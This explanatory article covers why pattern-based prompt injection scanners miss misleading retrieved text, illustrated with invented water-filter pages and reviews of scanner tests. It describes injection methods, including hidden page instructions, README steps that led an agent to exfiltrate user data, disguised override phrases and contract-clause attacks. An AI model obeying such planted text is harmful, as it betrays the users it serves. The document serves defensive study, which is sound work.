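# Why pattern-based injection scanning misses misleading text, and what checks on meaning can add

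## What injection scanners read

A prompt injection scanner inspects outside text before an AI system reads it, and blocks or marks whatever looks like an injection. Many assistants now work as agents, meaning that a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a web browser. In doing so, it reads web pages, emails and documents that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Third parties plant instructions in some of that text to make the model follow them instead of, or as well as, the user's. This is called indirect prompt injection.

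The simplest injection scanner is a pattern scanner, a program that flags text matching a fixed list of strings, signatures or regular expressions (search patterns that tolerate some variation). A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be an injection. Some developers instead use a model judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is an injection. Developers have mostly used these tools to look for planted commands. But a text without commands can still mislead through a false claim, a forged source or an omission, and a scanner that searches for command phrases will find no match in it.

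### From the search result to the model

Suppose a user asks an agent which home water filter removes lead. The agent queries a search engine, chooses among the results and fetches a few pages. In a similar example from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), a shopper wants a summary of product reviews, and the agent fetches the page by calling a page-reading tool that returns its content.

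That content differs from what a person would see on the screen. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks against web agents, lists several forms the content can take, including the page's text, its HTML code, the accessibility data that screen readers use, and the rendered page. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues point out in *AI Agent Traps* (Google DeepMind, March 2026) that agents parse comments and metadata in the code that a browser never displays. Retrieved text is any text from outside that the system places in the model's input, whatever its form and whichever tool fetched it.

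The system joins this text to the developer's instructions and the user's question, and the model receives them as one input. An agent repeats this cycle many times. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), the agent observes the page at each step and responds with a browser action, and the changed page becomes the next observation. The benchmark runs on copies of six services, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, which its designers picked because ordinary users can write in so many places on them, such as reviews, comments, posts and profiles. A reputable web address is therefore weak evidence that the text on a page is trustworthy, because a dishonest user may have written some of it.

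### Why the model cannot simply ignore orders in a page

Developers tell language models to treat everything from outside as data and to take orders only from the user. This helps, but nothing enforces the rule. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed-in text apart so that the database can never run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and the tokens of a web page sit in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's request. David C gives the example of a recruiter's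 system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction instead of as data.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compared prompt injection to a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate it by whistling. A 1980s standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely. Developers can train a model to rank its user's instructions above anything in a document, or mark off the document with tags, but these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

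The boundary tends to hold, but not always, and researchers have measured how often it fails. Franklin and colleagues cite a study by Verma and Yadav, who put instructions into the HTML of 280 static web pages and found that 15 to 29% of the summaries changed, depending on the model. Franklin and colleagues also cite WASP, a benchmark in which simple hand-written injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, although attackers reached their full goal much less often.

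### Where the scanner sits

Because a model may obey what it reads, developers check the text first, usually after it is extracted and before it is inserted into the model's input. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls this arrangement "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary between the agent and the outside world classifies inputs as malicious injections or ordinary text. Franklin and colleagues add two other controls, a source filter that judges a site's credibility before its content enters and a monitor that checks for sudden shifts in the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) also treats automated monitors as one layer among several, alongside safety training, isolated environments for running code, and requests for the user's confirmation before a purchase.

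A scanner's position determines what it receives. If it receives a page's raw code and the model receives the parsed text, they examine slightly different documents, and Franklin and colleagues describe a class of attack that exploits the difference. More important for misleading text, a scanner may receive the page without the user's question. OpenAI concedes that well-developed attacks usually get past intermediary scanners, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, "often without necessary context".

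David C recommends limiting what the agent can do, with fixed safeguards outside the model on the tools and data it can reach. These safeguards work without reading the text at all, and they are good protection for a bank account or an inbox. They do little for the person with lead in the tap water, because the agent only gives advice and there is no forbidden action to block. Schlichtkrull (2025) likewise notes in *Attacks by Content* that attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" fall outside the scope of the usual injection defences.

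### Five pages about water filters

In *Choose the water filter that's right for you* (2025), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises buyers to look for two certifications on the box. NSF/ANSI 53 for lead reduction covers dissolved lead, and NSF/ANSI 42 for particulate reduction (Class 1) means the filter catches very small particles that may contain lead. EPA's *Consumer Tool for Identifying Point-of-Use and Pitcher Filters Certified to Reduce Lead* covers filters that an accredited body has evaluated against both standards, with lead reduced to 5 parts per billion or less. A good lead filter therefore has both certifications, but 42 alone is no evidence that it reduces dissolved lead. Standard 42 deals mainly with chlorine, taste and odour, and TapWaterData, a consumer website and a weaker source than EPA, says that a pitcher with only that certificate has no verified lead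 reduction.

Now suppose that the search may return any of these five pages, all invented for illustration.

1. The override page contains a command to the agent to ignore its instructions and recommend a certain brand, which does not exist.
2. The polite-instruction page contains a courteous request that AI assistants list the same brand first.
3. The invented-test page requests nothing. It cites a laboratory test in which the brand removed almost all the lead, and no laboratory ever ran that test.
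4. The wrong-certificate page truthfully states that a filter has NSF/ANSI 42 certification for chlorine, taste and odour. It never mentions that lead falls under NSF/ANSI 53.
5. The security article explains how sellers try to manipulate AI shopping advice, takes water filters as its case, and quotes an override phrase to warn readers about it.

Three different questions apply to each page, and the answers do not line up.

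| Page | Does it contain a known phrase? | Does it give an order? | Does it mislead this user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent obeys |
| Polite instruction | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the agent obeys |
| Invented test | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong certificate | No | No | Yes |
| Security article | Yes | No, it quotes one | No |

A pattern scanner checks only for known phrases. Here it would catch the override page, pass three pages that can leave the user with the wrong filter, and flag the security article, which is harmless. Five made-up pages can't measure a scanner's error rates, but they illustrate what those rates count. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that a check passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Flagging the security article is also over-defence, which means flagging or rejecting harmless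 text because it resembles an attack.

Whether a text gives an order depends on its meaning and is harder to judge than it looks. A directive is text that tells the reader or the model to do something, and most directives on the web are innocent, such as the instruction in a water filter manual to flush the cartridge before use. The opposite difficulty arises when a security article quotes a command. A person sees at once that the command is not addressed to anyone, but a model processes the quotation marks as more tokens and might conceivably follow the command anyway.

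Whether a text misleads depends on the reader's question. Misleading text leads a reader with a given question to a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it and even if each sentence is true. The wrong-certificate page is a good answer for someone who wants to get rid of a chlorine taste, but it suggests to someone worried about lead that a certified filter is a safe filter. A copywriter who has never heard of AI agents could have written the page without meaning to mislead anyone.

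A semantic check examines what retrieved text means. It may test whether the text gives orders, whether it is true, whether it answers the question, or whether other sources support it. These checks are not interchangeable. Cross-source verification, which tests a claim against other sources before the system relies on it, could expose the invented test. It would not help the user with the wrong-certificate page, because the one claim on that page is correct. The sign that the page is misleading is the mismatch between its certificate and the question.

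### Instructions against data

Schlichtkrull, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, calls the wider problem "attack by content", in which false, biased or selective information steers an AI system without an injected instruction. He places it in a two-by-two scheme based on whether the harmful text works as an instruction or as data, and whether the user typed it or the system retrieved it.

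| | Direct (the user supplies the text) | Indirect (the system retrieves the text) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to act as a character without restrictions | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page contains an order to send bitcoin |
| Data | Persuasive prompts: a user tells a family story to coax out a forbidden answer | Attack by content: a travel page promises free flights for life in return for a bitcoin payment |

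His clearest illustration is a pair of messages from a seller of airline tickets. Both offer tickets for £100. One goes on to tell the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an order. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the seller keeps that promise, the agent should probably buy. If the seller is lying, the message is an attack, and it is the same message, letter for letter. Schlichtkrull accordingly treats the readiness of models to be swayed by what they read as useful in itself, since an agent that learned nothing from its sources would be no use for research. (His experiments, in which models usually passed doctored documents on to the user, come later.)

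The two rows are less distinct than the table suggests. The travel page in Schlichtkrull's data row uses the imperative, as advertisements generally do, to urge the agent to secure free flights by paying. It counts as data because the agent would comply out of belief in the offer. OpenAI's 2025 explainer uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly, applying it to an email whose misinformation tricks a model into sharing bank statements. Under Schlichtkrull's scheme, that email would count as an attack by content unless it also gave an order.

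Schlichtkrull also grades documents by intent. His scale rises from incidental falsehoods such as rumours, through satire and disinformation, to "botbait", which is disinformation made specifically to fool AI agents. His example of botbait is the fake marketplace listing that includes a warning for human shoppers but is meant to fool automated buyers. The wrong-certificate page does not fit on this scale because nothing in it is false.

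### Content injection and semantic manipulation

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the agent they target. Their six classes of "trap" are content injection (perception), semantic manipulation (reasoning), cognitive state traps (memory and learning), behavioural control (action), systemic traps (interactions among many agents) and human-in-the-loop traps (the person supervising). Content injection hides commands where machines will parse them but people will not see them: in page code, media files, formatting syntax, or a version of the page that the server shows only to agents. Semantic manipulation skews the agent's reasoning without an overt command, for instance by filling a page with authoritative or emotional language. Their evidence includes a study by Germani and Spitale, in which models judged identical passages differently when the researchers changed the author's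 name. This finding is directly relevant to a page that invokes a laboratory's authority.

The evidence is stronger for some classes of trap than for others. Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. But the paper itself describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical than the others.

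The scheme's categories also don't separate orders from claims. Semantic manipulation includes a subtype in which the attacker presents malicious instructions as educational or hypothetical. The override page would count as content injection if its command were hidden in the code, but the paper discusses jailbreaks in plain view under behavioural control. The invented test comes closest to what the paper calls knowledge poisoning, the planting of fabricated statements in sources that an agent will search, which it classes under memory and learning. The wrong-certificate page is not a trap in the paper's sense, because nobody engineered it to misdirect an agent. Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to separate such traps from content that an agent merely misunderstands. That distinction is sensible for assigning blame, but a user who buys the wrong filter is equally affected in both cases.

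## What text alone can and cannot show

The same sentence can be true on one web page and false on another. Suppose a seller has a filter tested and then accurately reports, "An independent laboratory found that our filter removes 99% of lead." The seller behind the invented-test page writes the same sentence without testing anything. A scanner that receives only the text has the same input in both cases, so it classifies both pages the same way and is wrong about one of them.

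### The same-text argument

A scanner that reads only the text always gives the same verdict (flag or pass) for the same text. But whether a sentence about a laboratory experiment is true also depends on what happened in the laboratory. If two pages have identical text and only one of them is true, the scanner must give the wrong verdict for one of them.

A text-only scanner's error rate depends on how often the sentence is true. Let p be the share of pages containing the sentence that are truthful. If the scanner passes the sentence, it errs on the untruthful pages, a share of 1 − p. If it flags the sentence, it errs on the truthful pages, a share of p. The lowest error rate it can achieve is therefore min(p, 1 − p). Flagging at random does not help, because flagging with probability q gives an expected error rate of qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), a weighted average of p and 1 − p that cannot be lower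 than the smaller of the two.

If p has an illustrative value of 0.7 for the sentence on the invented-test page, then of 100 pages with this sentence, 70 report a real test and 30 report an invented one.

| Rule | Invented tests missed | Honest pages flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every page | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Flag every page | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Flag at random, half the time | 15 (on average) | 35 (on average) | 50 |

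The best rule is to pass every page, which is the same as having no scanner. Its error is 30%, and a better model given the same text can't reduce it. Flagging all 100 pages makes sense if the developer considers a missed falsehood more than 70/30, or about 2.3 times, as bad as a false alarm. But this only replaces missed falsehoods with false alarms, and the scanner still can't distinguish the honest pages from the dishonest ones.

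The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any rule can reach with the information available. For a stream of pages, it is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all the texts, weighted by how often each text occurs, where p is the probability that a given text is misleading. Theorists have also proved limits, under cryptographic assumptions, for filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Those limits apply to disguised content that a stronger filter could decode, but more computing power cannot help a filter distinguish two identical sentences when only one is misleading.

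A model judge can check some claims against facts it learned in training. The sentence "NSF/ANSI 42 covers the removal of dissolved lead" is false wherever it appears, so p is 0, the error bound is 0, and a model that has learned what the standard covers can flag the sentence every time. In a claim about one filter's laboratory test, naming the brand makes the sentence unique and fixes whether it is true, but the name helps only a scanner that has other information about that brand. Without that information, p is the probability that a claim of this sort is true, and the same bound applies on average. A model judge is in this position with any filter that came to market after its training, and with any certificate that its issuer withdrew last month.

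### Wording, function and truth

Identical sentences are the hardest case, but pattern scanners also miss pages whose text contains the information a better check would need. It helps to distinguish three gaps.

The wording gap exists because a list of phrases is finite, while the same order can be phrased in unlimited ways. The list misses the polite-instruction page for this reason. A developer can narrow the gap by adding entries, but each entry covers only the phrasings it matches, and looser patterns will also match more harmless text, such as the security article. A classifier has an advantage because it learns from examples and can score a phrasing it has never seen. In principle, it can detect the order because the order is in the text.

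The function gap is the difference between recognising suspicious words and recognising what a sentence does, such as giving an order or supplying information. One of Schlichtkrull's two messages from the ticket seller orders the agent to ignore competitors, while the other offers a refund, and no list of phrases captures that difference in general. Classifiers and model judges can narrow this gap too, with some help from context, such as whom the text addresses. But even a classifier that closed the gap completely would let the invented-test page through, and it would be correct by its own standard because the page gives no order.

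The truth gap is the gap between what a page claims and what is true. The same-text argument applies here too, so the check needs something besides the text. Suppose the laboratory publishes a list of the filters it has tested. Of the 70 honest sellers, 65 appear on the list, and so do 2 of the 30 dishonest ones because of clerical mistakes. A check that passes only the listed filters flags 5 honest pages and misses 2 invented tests, so it makes 7 errors in 100 instead of 30. The list helps because, although the pages are identical, the share of truthful sellers is much higher among the listed ones than among the unlisted ones. If dishonest sellers could write their own entries, that difference would disappear, and so would the gain.

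| Gap | Pattern list | Classifier or model judge | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: a known order in new words | Narrows it one entry at a time | Narrows it by generalising from examples | Little use |
| Function: order or information | Hardly narrows it | Narrows it, with errors | Some use, if it shows whom the text addresses |
| Truth: accurate or false | Does not narrow it | Narrows it only where style or remembered facts give a clue | Narrows it where reliable evidence exists |

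### Omission depends on the question

The wrong-certificate page needs separate treatment because its one claim is true, so outside evidence would only confirm it. The page misleads by leaving out information, and which information is missing depends on the user's question.

Suppose an agent fetches this page 100 times, 80 times for people who dislike the taste of chlorine and 20 times for people worried about lead. A check that never receives the question has the same input all 100 times. If it passes the page, it fails the 20 people who asked about lead, but if it flags the page, it withholds a good answer from the other 80. The arithmetic is the same as for the invented test, except that here the question varies and the facts stay fixed. Giving the check the question would help, provided it also has the information that lead falls under NSF/ANSI 53, but giving it more sources about the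 filter's certificate would not.

Searching a page for gaps in general would not be enough, because every page leaves out almost everything. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, review a psychological account called information manipulation theory, in which deceivers break the ordinary norms of conversation on the quantity, quality, relevance and manner of information. Omission breaks the norm of quantity, and judging whether a speaker gave enough information requires knowing what the listener needed. A system therefore can't scan a page once and reuse the verdict for everyone. It has to check the page about taste again when somebody asks about lead.

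### Style as a clue to falsehood

The same-text argument is strict only for identical text. If false pages tend to be worded differently from true ones, a text-only check can beat chance. Suppose there are 200 pages about laboratory tests. Half are in sober prose, and 70 of those 100 are truthful. The other half are loud, full of capitals and exclamation marks, and only 20 of those are truthful. A rule that ignores style does best by flagging all 200 pages, which wrongly flags the 90 truthful ones, an error rate of 45%. A rule that passes the sober pages and flags the loud ones makes 30 + 20 = 50 errors, or 25%. This improvement lasts only as long as the difference in style. If the sellers with loud pages have a language model rewrite them in sober prose, the check can no longer tell the two groups apart, and the best rule again makes 90 errors.

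Researchers have reported far better results than this for detecting fake news, often with accuracy above 98%. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines one of the corpora behind such figures. It contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The true and false labels therefore also separate publishers. A classifier that read only the subject field reached a perfect score, because the two groups shared no subject labels.

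Verma then removed the subject field, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles. A simple model based on word frequencies still had an F1 score of 0.98 (the maximum is 1). F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fakes that the model flags. Deleting the thousand most predictive words lowered the score only to 0.93. The words that pointed to genuine articles included "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video" and "getty" (from photo credits) pointed to fake ones. These words reflect how a newsroom and a website format their copy, and have little to do with whether a story is true.

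Verma also tested the trained models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models gave a false item a higher score than a true one 54 to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%, and none of them beat the rule of always choosing the more common label. A larger language model, DistilBERT, did no better on LIAR, although it had scored 0.999 within the original corpus. This is a preprint by a single author about a single corpus, and LIAR's statements average 18 words or word-pieces against about 415 for the news articles, so some of the drop may come from the change of format. The audit shows that a model can score very high on one corpus and have almost no ability to judge truth elsewhere, but it does not show that style is useless everywhere.

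Potthast and colleagues (2018), whose results *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) summarises, used style to distinguish hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones and reached an F1 score of 0.78. For fake news, the score was 0.46. Writers with strong political views apparently have a recognisable style, but it is a poor guide to whether their facts are right.

### When a machine writes the text

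It might be possible to detect human liars by their style, because lying changes how they write. There is no similar reason for a language model's style to change when it writes something false. In 2019, two groups studied what this means for detection, using models that are now very old.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. They then trained detectors on 5,000 of Grover's articles and 5,000 human-written ones. A detector built from Grover itself reached 92% accuracy, and the best of the others reached 73%. Each article was labelled "human" or "machine" regardless of whether it was true, so these figures don't measure the detection of falsehood, although later writers sometimes cite them as if they did. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites,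 human raters' average score for trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3, so a better style made dubious content more credible.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tests whether stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can separate true text from false when the same model writes both. The model, Grover, answered questions about CNN articles, and annotators threw out the nonsensical answers and labelled the rest true or false. A Grover-based detector trained on examples of both was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of that margin came from length, because false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

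In another test, Schuster and colleagues reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding and removing negations. The detector scored 53%, hardly better than guessing, when an article had two reversed statements, and 65% when it had ten. The same kind of detector could spot a single machine-written sentence at the end of a human-written article with 95% accuracy, so its architecture could pick up small changes, but it was much better at detecting who had written a sentence than whether the sentence was true.

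In a small comparison in the same paper, one volunteer judged about 100 of Grover's answers from the text alone and reached an F1 score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. With one person in each condition, the result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the argument that outside sources supply information the text lacks.

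Today's models were trained on far more text than Grover was, so a modern judge might recognise some reversed statements from its knowledge of the facts. The 2019 results show that style was a weak signal when the writer was the same, but they don't rule out better results from a model with more knowledge. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* describes language models' judgements of truth as increasingly capable but unstable. It also cites a 2023 study in which detectors mistook genuine news for fake after a language model had paraphrased it. An honest seller who uses a language model to tidy up a product page could trigger a similar false alarm.

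More recent work suggests that the link between style and deceit is weakening. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a July 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues, describes a growing literature on attacks that keep a false claim's meaning but change its tone, sentiment or signs of credibility. It concludes that such attacks increasingly separate deceptive meaning from the surface cues that detectors rely on. This is a judgement about the direction of research, not a measure of how common such attacks are on the web.

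Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. They built three datasets this way, in German and English, and compared them with older deception datasets. The usual linguistic signs of lying had almost no correlation with the labels in the new datasets. In the older ones, some signs correlated weakly with the labels, but those signs differed between datasets. Models that did well on the older datasets performed close to chance on the new ones. Language models, including larger ones, called most texts truthful, but prompting them to reason step by step made them more likely to call texts deceptive.

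Those experiments concern sincerity rather than truth. Someone who argues that the Earth orbits the Sun but doesn't believe it counts as deceptive, although the claim is correct. When scanning retrieved text, whether a claim is true matters more than whether its author believes it, and the copywriter of the wrong-certificate page may have been sincere. Still, the result rules out one possible shortcut, finding misleading pages by detecting an intention to mislead.

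### How well people detect lies

People detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, and found an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would usually give 50%. The judges recognised 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, because they leaned towards believing people. Experts such as police officers and auditors averaged 54.5% and everybody else 53.3%, but there was no significant difference in the studies that compared both groups on the same statements. Papers on this subject often cite the weakness of human lie detection and sometimes overstate it. Schlichtkrull, for instance, cites Bond and DePaulo when writing that human experts perform at or below chance, although the experts' average was slightly above it.

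Most of these judges watched short recordings of strangers, which is quite different from reading a product page. Judges who had only a written transcript did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, so most of the little information available seems to have been in the words. The 54% figure measures human performance, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what a machine could extract from the same words.

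Judges in these experiments had to decide on the spot and could not gather further information. Bond and DePaulo regard this as a limitation, because people who describe how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say they found out days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or other people. A text-only scanner has the same limitation as the judges, because it cannot look for evidence outside the text.

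### OpenAI's comparison with lie detection

The same lack of outside information explains why OpenAI said in March 2026 that well-developed attacks are as hard for a scanner to spot as lies. The remark carries some weight because OpenAI runs agents at scale and sees the attacks that outside researchers report to it. But it is a judgement from experience, and the article gives no error rates for any scanner. The only success rate it reports is for an emailed attack on ChatGPT, which worked in 50% of trials when the user made a particular request. That figure measures the assistant's behaviour and doesn't show how often a scanner would have flagged the email.

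The attack was also only partly a case of misleading content, because the business email mixed ordinary office tasks with orders to an AI assistant and assured the assistant that it had authority to carry them out. A good classifier might have recognised the orders from the text, but it could not have learned from the email whether the assurance was true. Companies send their staff and software legitimate instructions in much the same tone, so a scanner would need to know whether this company had such a process and whether the sender could speak for the company. The function gap and the truth gap overlap here, because whether the order is acceptable or an attack depends on whether the claim about authority is true.

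OpenAI's comparison supports the view that reading input more closely will not be enough to catch attacks that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It does not show how often pages that make claims but give no orders get past scanners, or that detection would still fail if the scanner had the missing context. The company's own records could supply much of that context for the email, but somebody would have to ask the laboratory about the invented test.

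## Tests of pattern scanners

OpenRouter forwards developers' requests to language models run by other companies, and it offers a free pattern scanner that checks each request on the way. Its documentation describes the scanner in enough detail to work out what would happen to the five water filter pages, but it gives no error rates. Evidence on those has to come from researchers who tested similar scanners.

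### How a regular expression matches

A regular expression describes a set of strings in a compact notation. This one matches claims about filters and lead:

`filters?\s+(remove|reduce)s?\s+(all\s+)?lead`

A question mark makes the letter or bracketed group before it optional, so `filters?` matches both "filter" and "filters". `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks, and the vertical bar separates alternatives. The program tries the pattern at the first character of the text, then at the second, and so on, until all the parts match in order or it reaches the end of the text.

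This pattern covers two forms of "filter", four verb forms, and an optional "all", which makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 word sequences. It misses "Takes the lead out of your water", which means the same thing. It also matches the warning "No pitcher filter removes lead for ever".

A signature is a stored pattern for a known attack. Some scanners write their signatures as rules for YARA, a tool for identifying suspicious files. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) explains that YARA rules use text strings, byte sequences, regular expressions and Boolean conditions. A rule can therefore require two phrases to occur together before it flags a file, which reduces false alarms but narrows what the rule catches.

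### How OpenRouter's scanner works

In *Guardrails*, Moberg (2026) announced the scanner in May with more than 30 regular expressions. Many come from a cheat sheet by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. By July, the list in OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* had 33 patterns in nine groups. They look for commands to drop earlier instructions, requests to reveal the developer's hidden prompt, announcements that the model is now in a special mode, and fake labels that make text look as if it came from the developer. The first pattern on the list, which looks for the best-known override command, has enough optional words and alternatives to match 640 different word sequences.

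The scanner first searches the original text. It then looks for disguised versions of the same phrases by decoding Base64 and hex (two ways of writing text as letters and digits), joining the letters of spaced-out words, and checking for keywords with scrambled middle letters. It also searches a copy of the text in which it has removed invisible characters and replaced lookalike foreign letters with Latin ones.

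The developer's settings determine how OpenRouter handles a match. In flag mode, OpenRouter records the match and forwards the request unchanged. In redact mode, it replaces the matched words with a placeholder. In block mode, it rejects the request.

The scanner is useful only if it receives the retrieved text. In June 2026, OpenRouter described the patterns as applying to "user-supplied message content". According to its November 2026 documentation, the default is much broader and includes text that tools return, though developers can still limit the scan to users' messages. But some model providers have their own formats for search results and documents, and OpenRouter forwards text in those formats without scanning it. A developer therefore has to find out how web pages reach the model before relying on the scanner. Tangle's *Guardrails* describes a similar service that checks only user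 messages for injection, so it would miss a page that arrives as a tool result.

OpenRouter also calls the scanner "a filter, not a security boundary". It warns that new or sophisticated injections may get through and that legitimate text about security testing may match its patterns. It advises developers to run the scanner in flag mode on their own traffic before letting it block anything, and to keep permissions and human approval in place wherever tools take actions.

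### The five pages in the scanner

If the agent fetches all five water filter pages and passes them on as ordinary tool results, the scanner checks them all. Its 33 patterns are a list of phrases, so they match only the override page, which contains a stock phrase, and the security article that quotes that phrase.

The article might match even without the quotation. One pattern matches the words "jailbreak prompt", which an article on the subject could easily contain. (A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its own rules.) Another matches any line that begins with "System:", because attackers use that label to imitate the developer. It would also match a line like "System: reverse osmosis, under sink", which might well appear in a water filter's specification sheet.

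None of the three modes gives a good result here. In flag mode, the model receives all five pages unchanged. In redact mode, the scanner removes the override phrase but leaves the rest of the override page, including its recommendation of a brand that does not exist. In block mode, OpenRouter rejects the whole request, so the user gets no answer. The security article alone would have caused this. OpenRouter lets developers exempt phrases they consider safe, but exempting the phrase in the article would also exempt it on the override page.

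### Respelled phrases and new phrasings

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the scanner searches it. The scanner flags a text x if its normalised form, N(x), contains a listed phrase. Many spellings have the same normalised form, so one pattern can catch all of them. With normalisation, the illustrative pattern above would also catch "f i l t e r  r e m o v e s  l e a d", or the same words with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

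But "takes the lead out of your water" is already in standard form, so normalisation leaves it unchanged, and a scanner that missed it before will still miss it. Better normalisation therefore helps catch disguised copies of phrases already on the list, but a new phrasing still needs a new entry.

OpenRouter built this limit into its check for misspellings. The check counts a misspelled phrase only if its corrected form matches a listed pattern, so that a typing error can't extend what the scanner blocks. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also proposes decoding and normalising text before checking it for signatures.

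Normalisation can also add false alarms. According to its documentation, OpenRouter removes accents before matching, so a line beginning with "Systém:" counts as a fake developer label, even though "systém" is the ordinary Czech word for "system".

### Installation files

In one of the most cited tests of rule-based scanners, *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files, which explain how to install and use software, from public repositories in five programming languages. In the set-up or requirements sections, they added instructions for an AI agent to send private data from the user's computer to someone else. The instructions looked like ordinary set-up steps, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, carried them out in up to 85% of trials. None of 15 people who reviewed such files for clarity identified the planted instruction,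 although nobody had asked them to look for security problems.

Kao and colleagues then ran 12 scanners from ProtectAI's LLM Guard toolkit on ordinary files, files with a planted instruction, and files that linked to such an instruction. Only four of the scanners flagged anything that mattered.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Ordinary files flagged | Files with an instruction flagged | Files linking to one flagged |
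|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize | Names, email addresses and other personal details | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode | Program code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings | Five banned words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | Injections | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The other eight scanners detected none of the attacks. BanCode and PromptInjection flagged harmful and harmless files equally often, so their flags don't help distinguish the two. BanSubstrings did best, but its flags are still weak evidence of harm. If 10 of 100 files contained a planted instruction, it would flag all 10 along with 63 of the 90 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. Kao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the commands, file paths and web addresses that installation files legitimately contain.

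The paper's settings make the result less damaging to pattern scanners than it looks. The five banned words were "test", "hello", "world", "private" and "secret", and it is hard to write a README without the first. The scanner called Regex contained a single pattern for access tokens, which are a kind of password, so its failure to find injections was a foregone conclusion. PromptInjection and BanCode use score thresholds, which suggests that they are trained models and not lists. The test therefore did not include a list of known injection phrases at all. Such a list would probably have flagged far fewer ordinary files, but it would also have missed most of the attacks, because they were worded as normal set-up steps. (The six language models that Kao and colleagues tried as judges rarely flagged ordinary files, though most of them missed nearly every linked instruction.)

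### Contracts

A list of actual injection phrases kept false alarms low in a test on legal contracts. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, considered a company that asks an AI system to review a contract written by the other side. The other side has a motive to insert text that makes the system answer wrongly, for instance about whether the contract guarantees a level of service. Heimann and colleagues wrote five regular expressions from published injection phrases before scoring any contracts, so they did not tune the patterns to the test.

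The five patterns flagged 2 of 683 commercial contracts (0.29%) and none of 510 contracts from a public collection. They caught 22.2% of the attacks because two of the nine attack templates contained a stock override phrase. Heimann and colleagues inserted each template into 60 contracts per collection, but a pattern either matches a template or doesn't, so the repetitions add no information about how many attacks the patterns would catch. If two more of the templates had contained stock phrases, the same scanner would have caught 44%.

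The seven templates that got through included orders drafted as ordinary contract clauses. These had the same purpose as the two the patterns caught, so the misses are examples of the wording gap. A developer could write looser patterns for legal commands, but those could also flag honest contracts, which consist largely of such commands. An honest contract might even reasonably contain an instruction for an AI reviewer to include the contract's date in its summary.

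Three more templates contained claims instead of orders, such as that lawyers for both sides had already settled the question. None of them contained an override phrase, so the five patterns could not match them. Heimann and colleagues left plain false statements out of the test because they considered checking them to be verification, not injection detection.

### How many attacks pattern lists catch

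Four other tests from 2026 include a scanner that relies wholly or largely on patterns, and their reported shares range from 14% to 73%.

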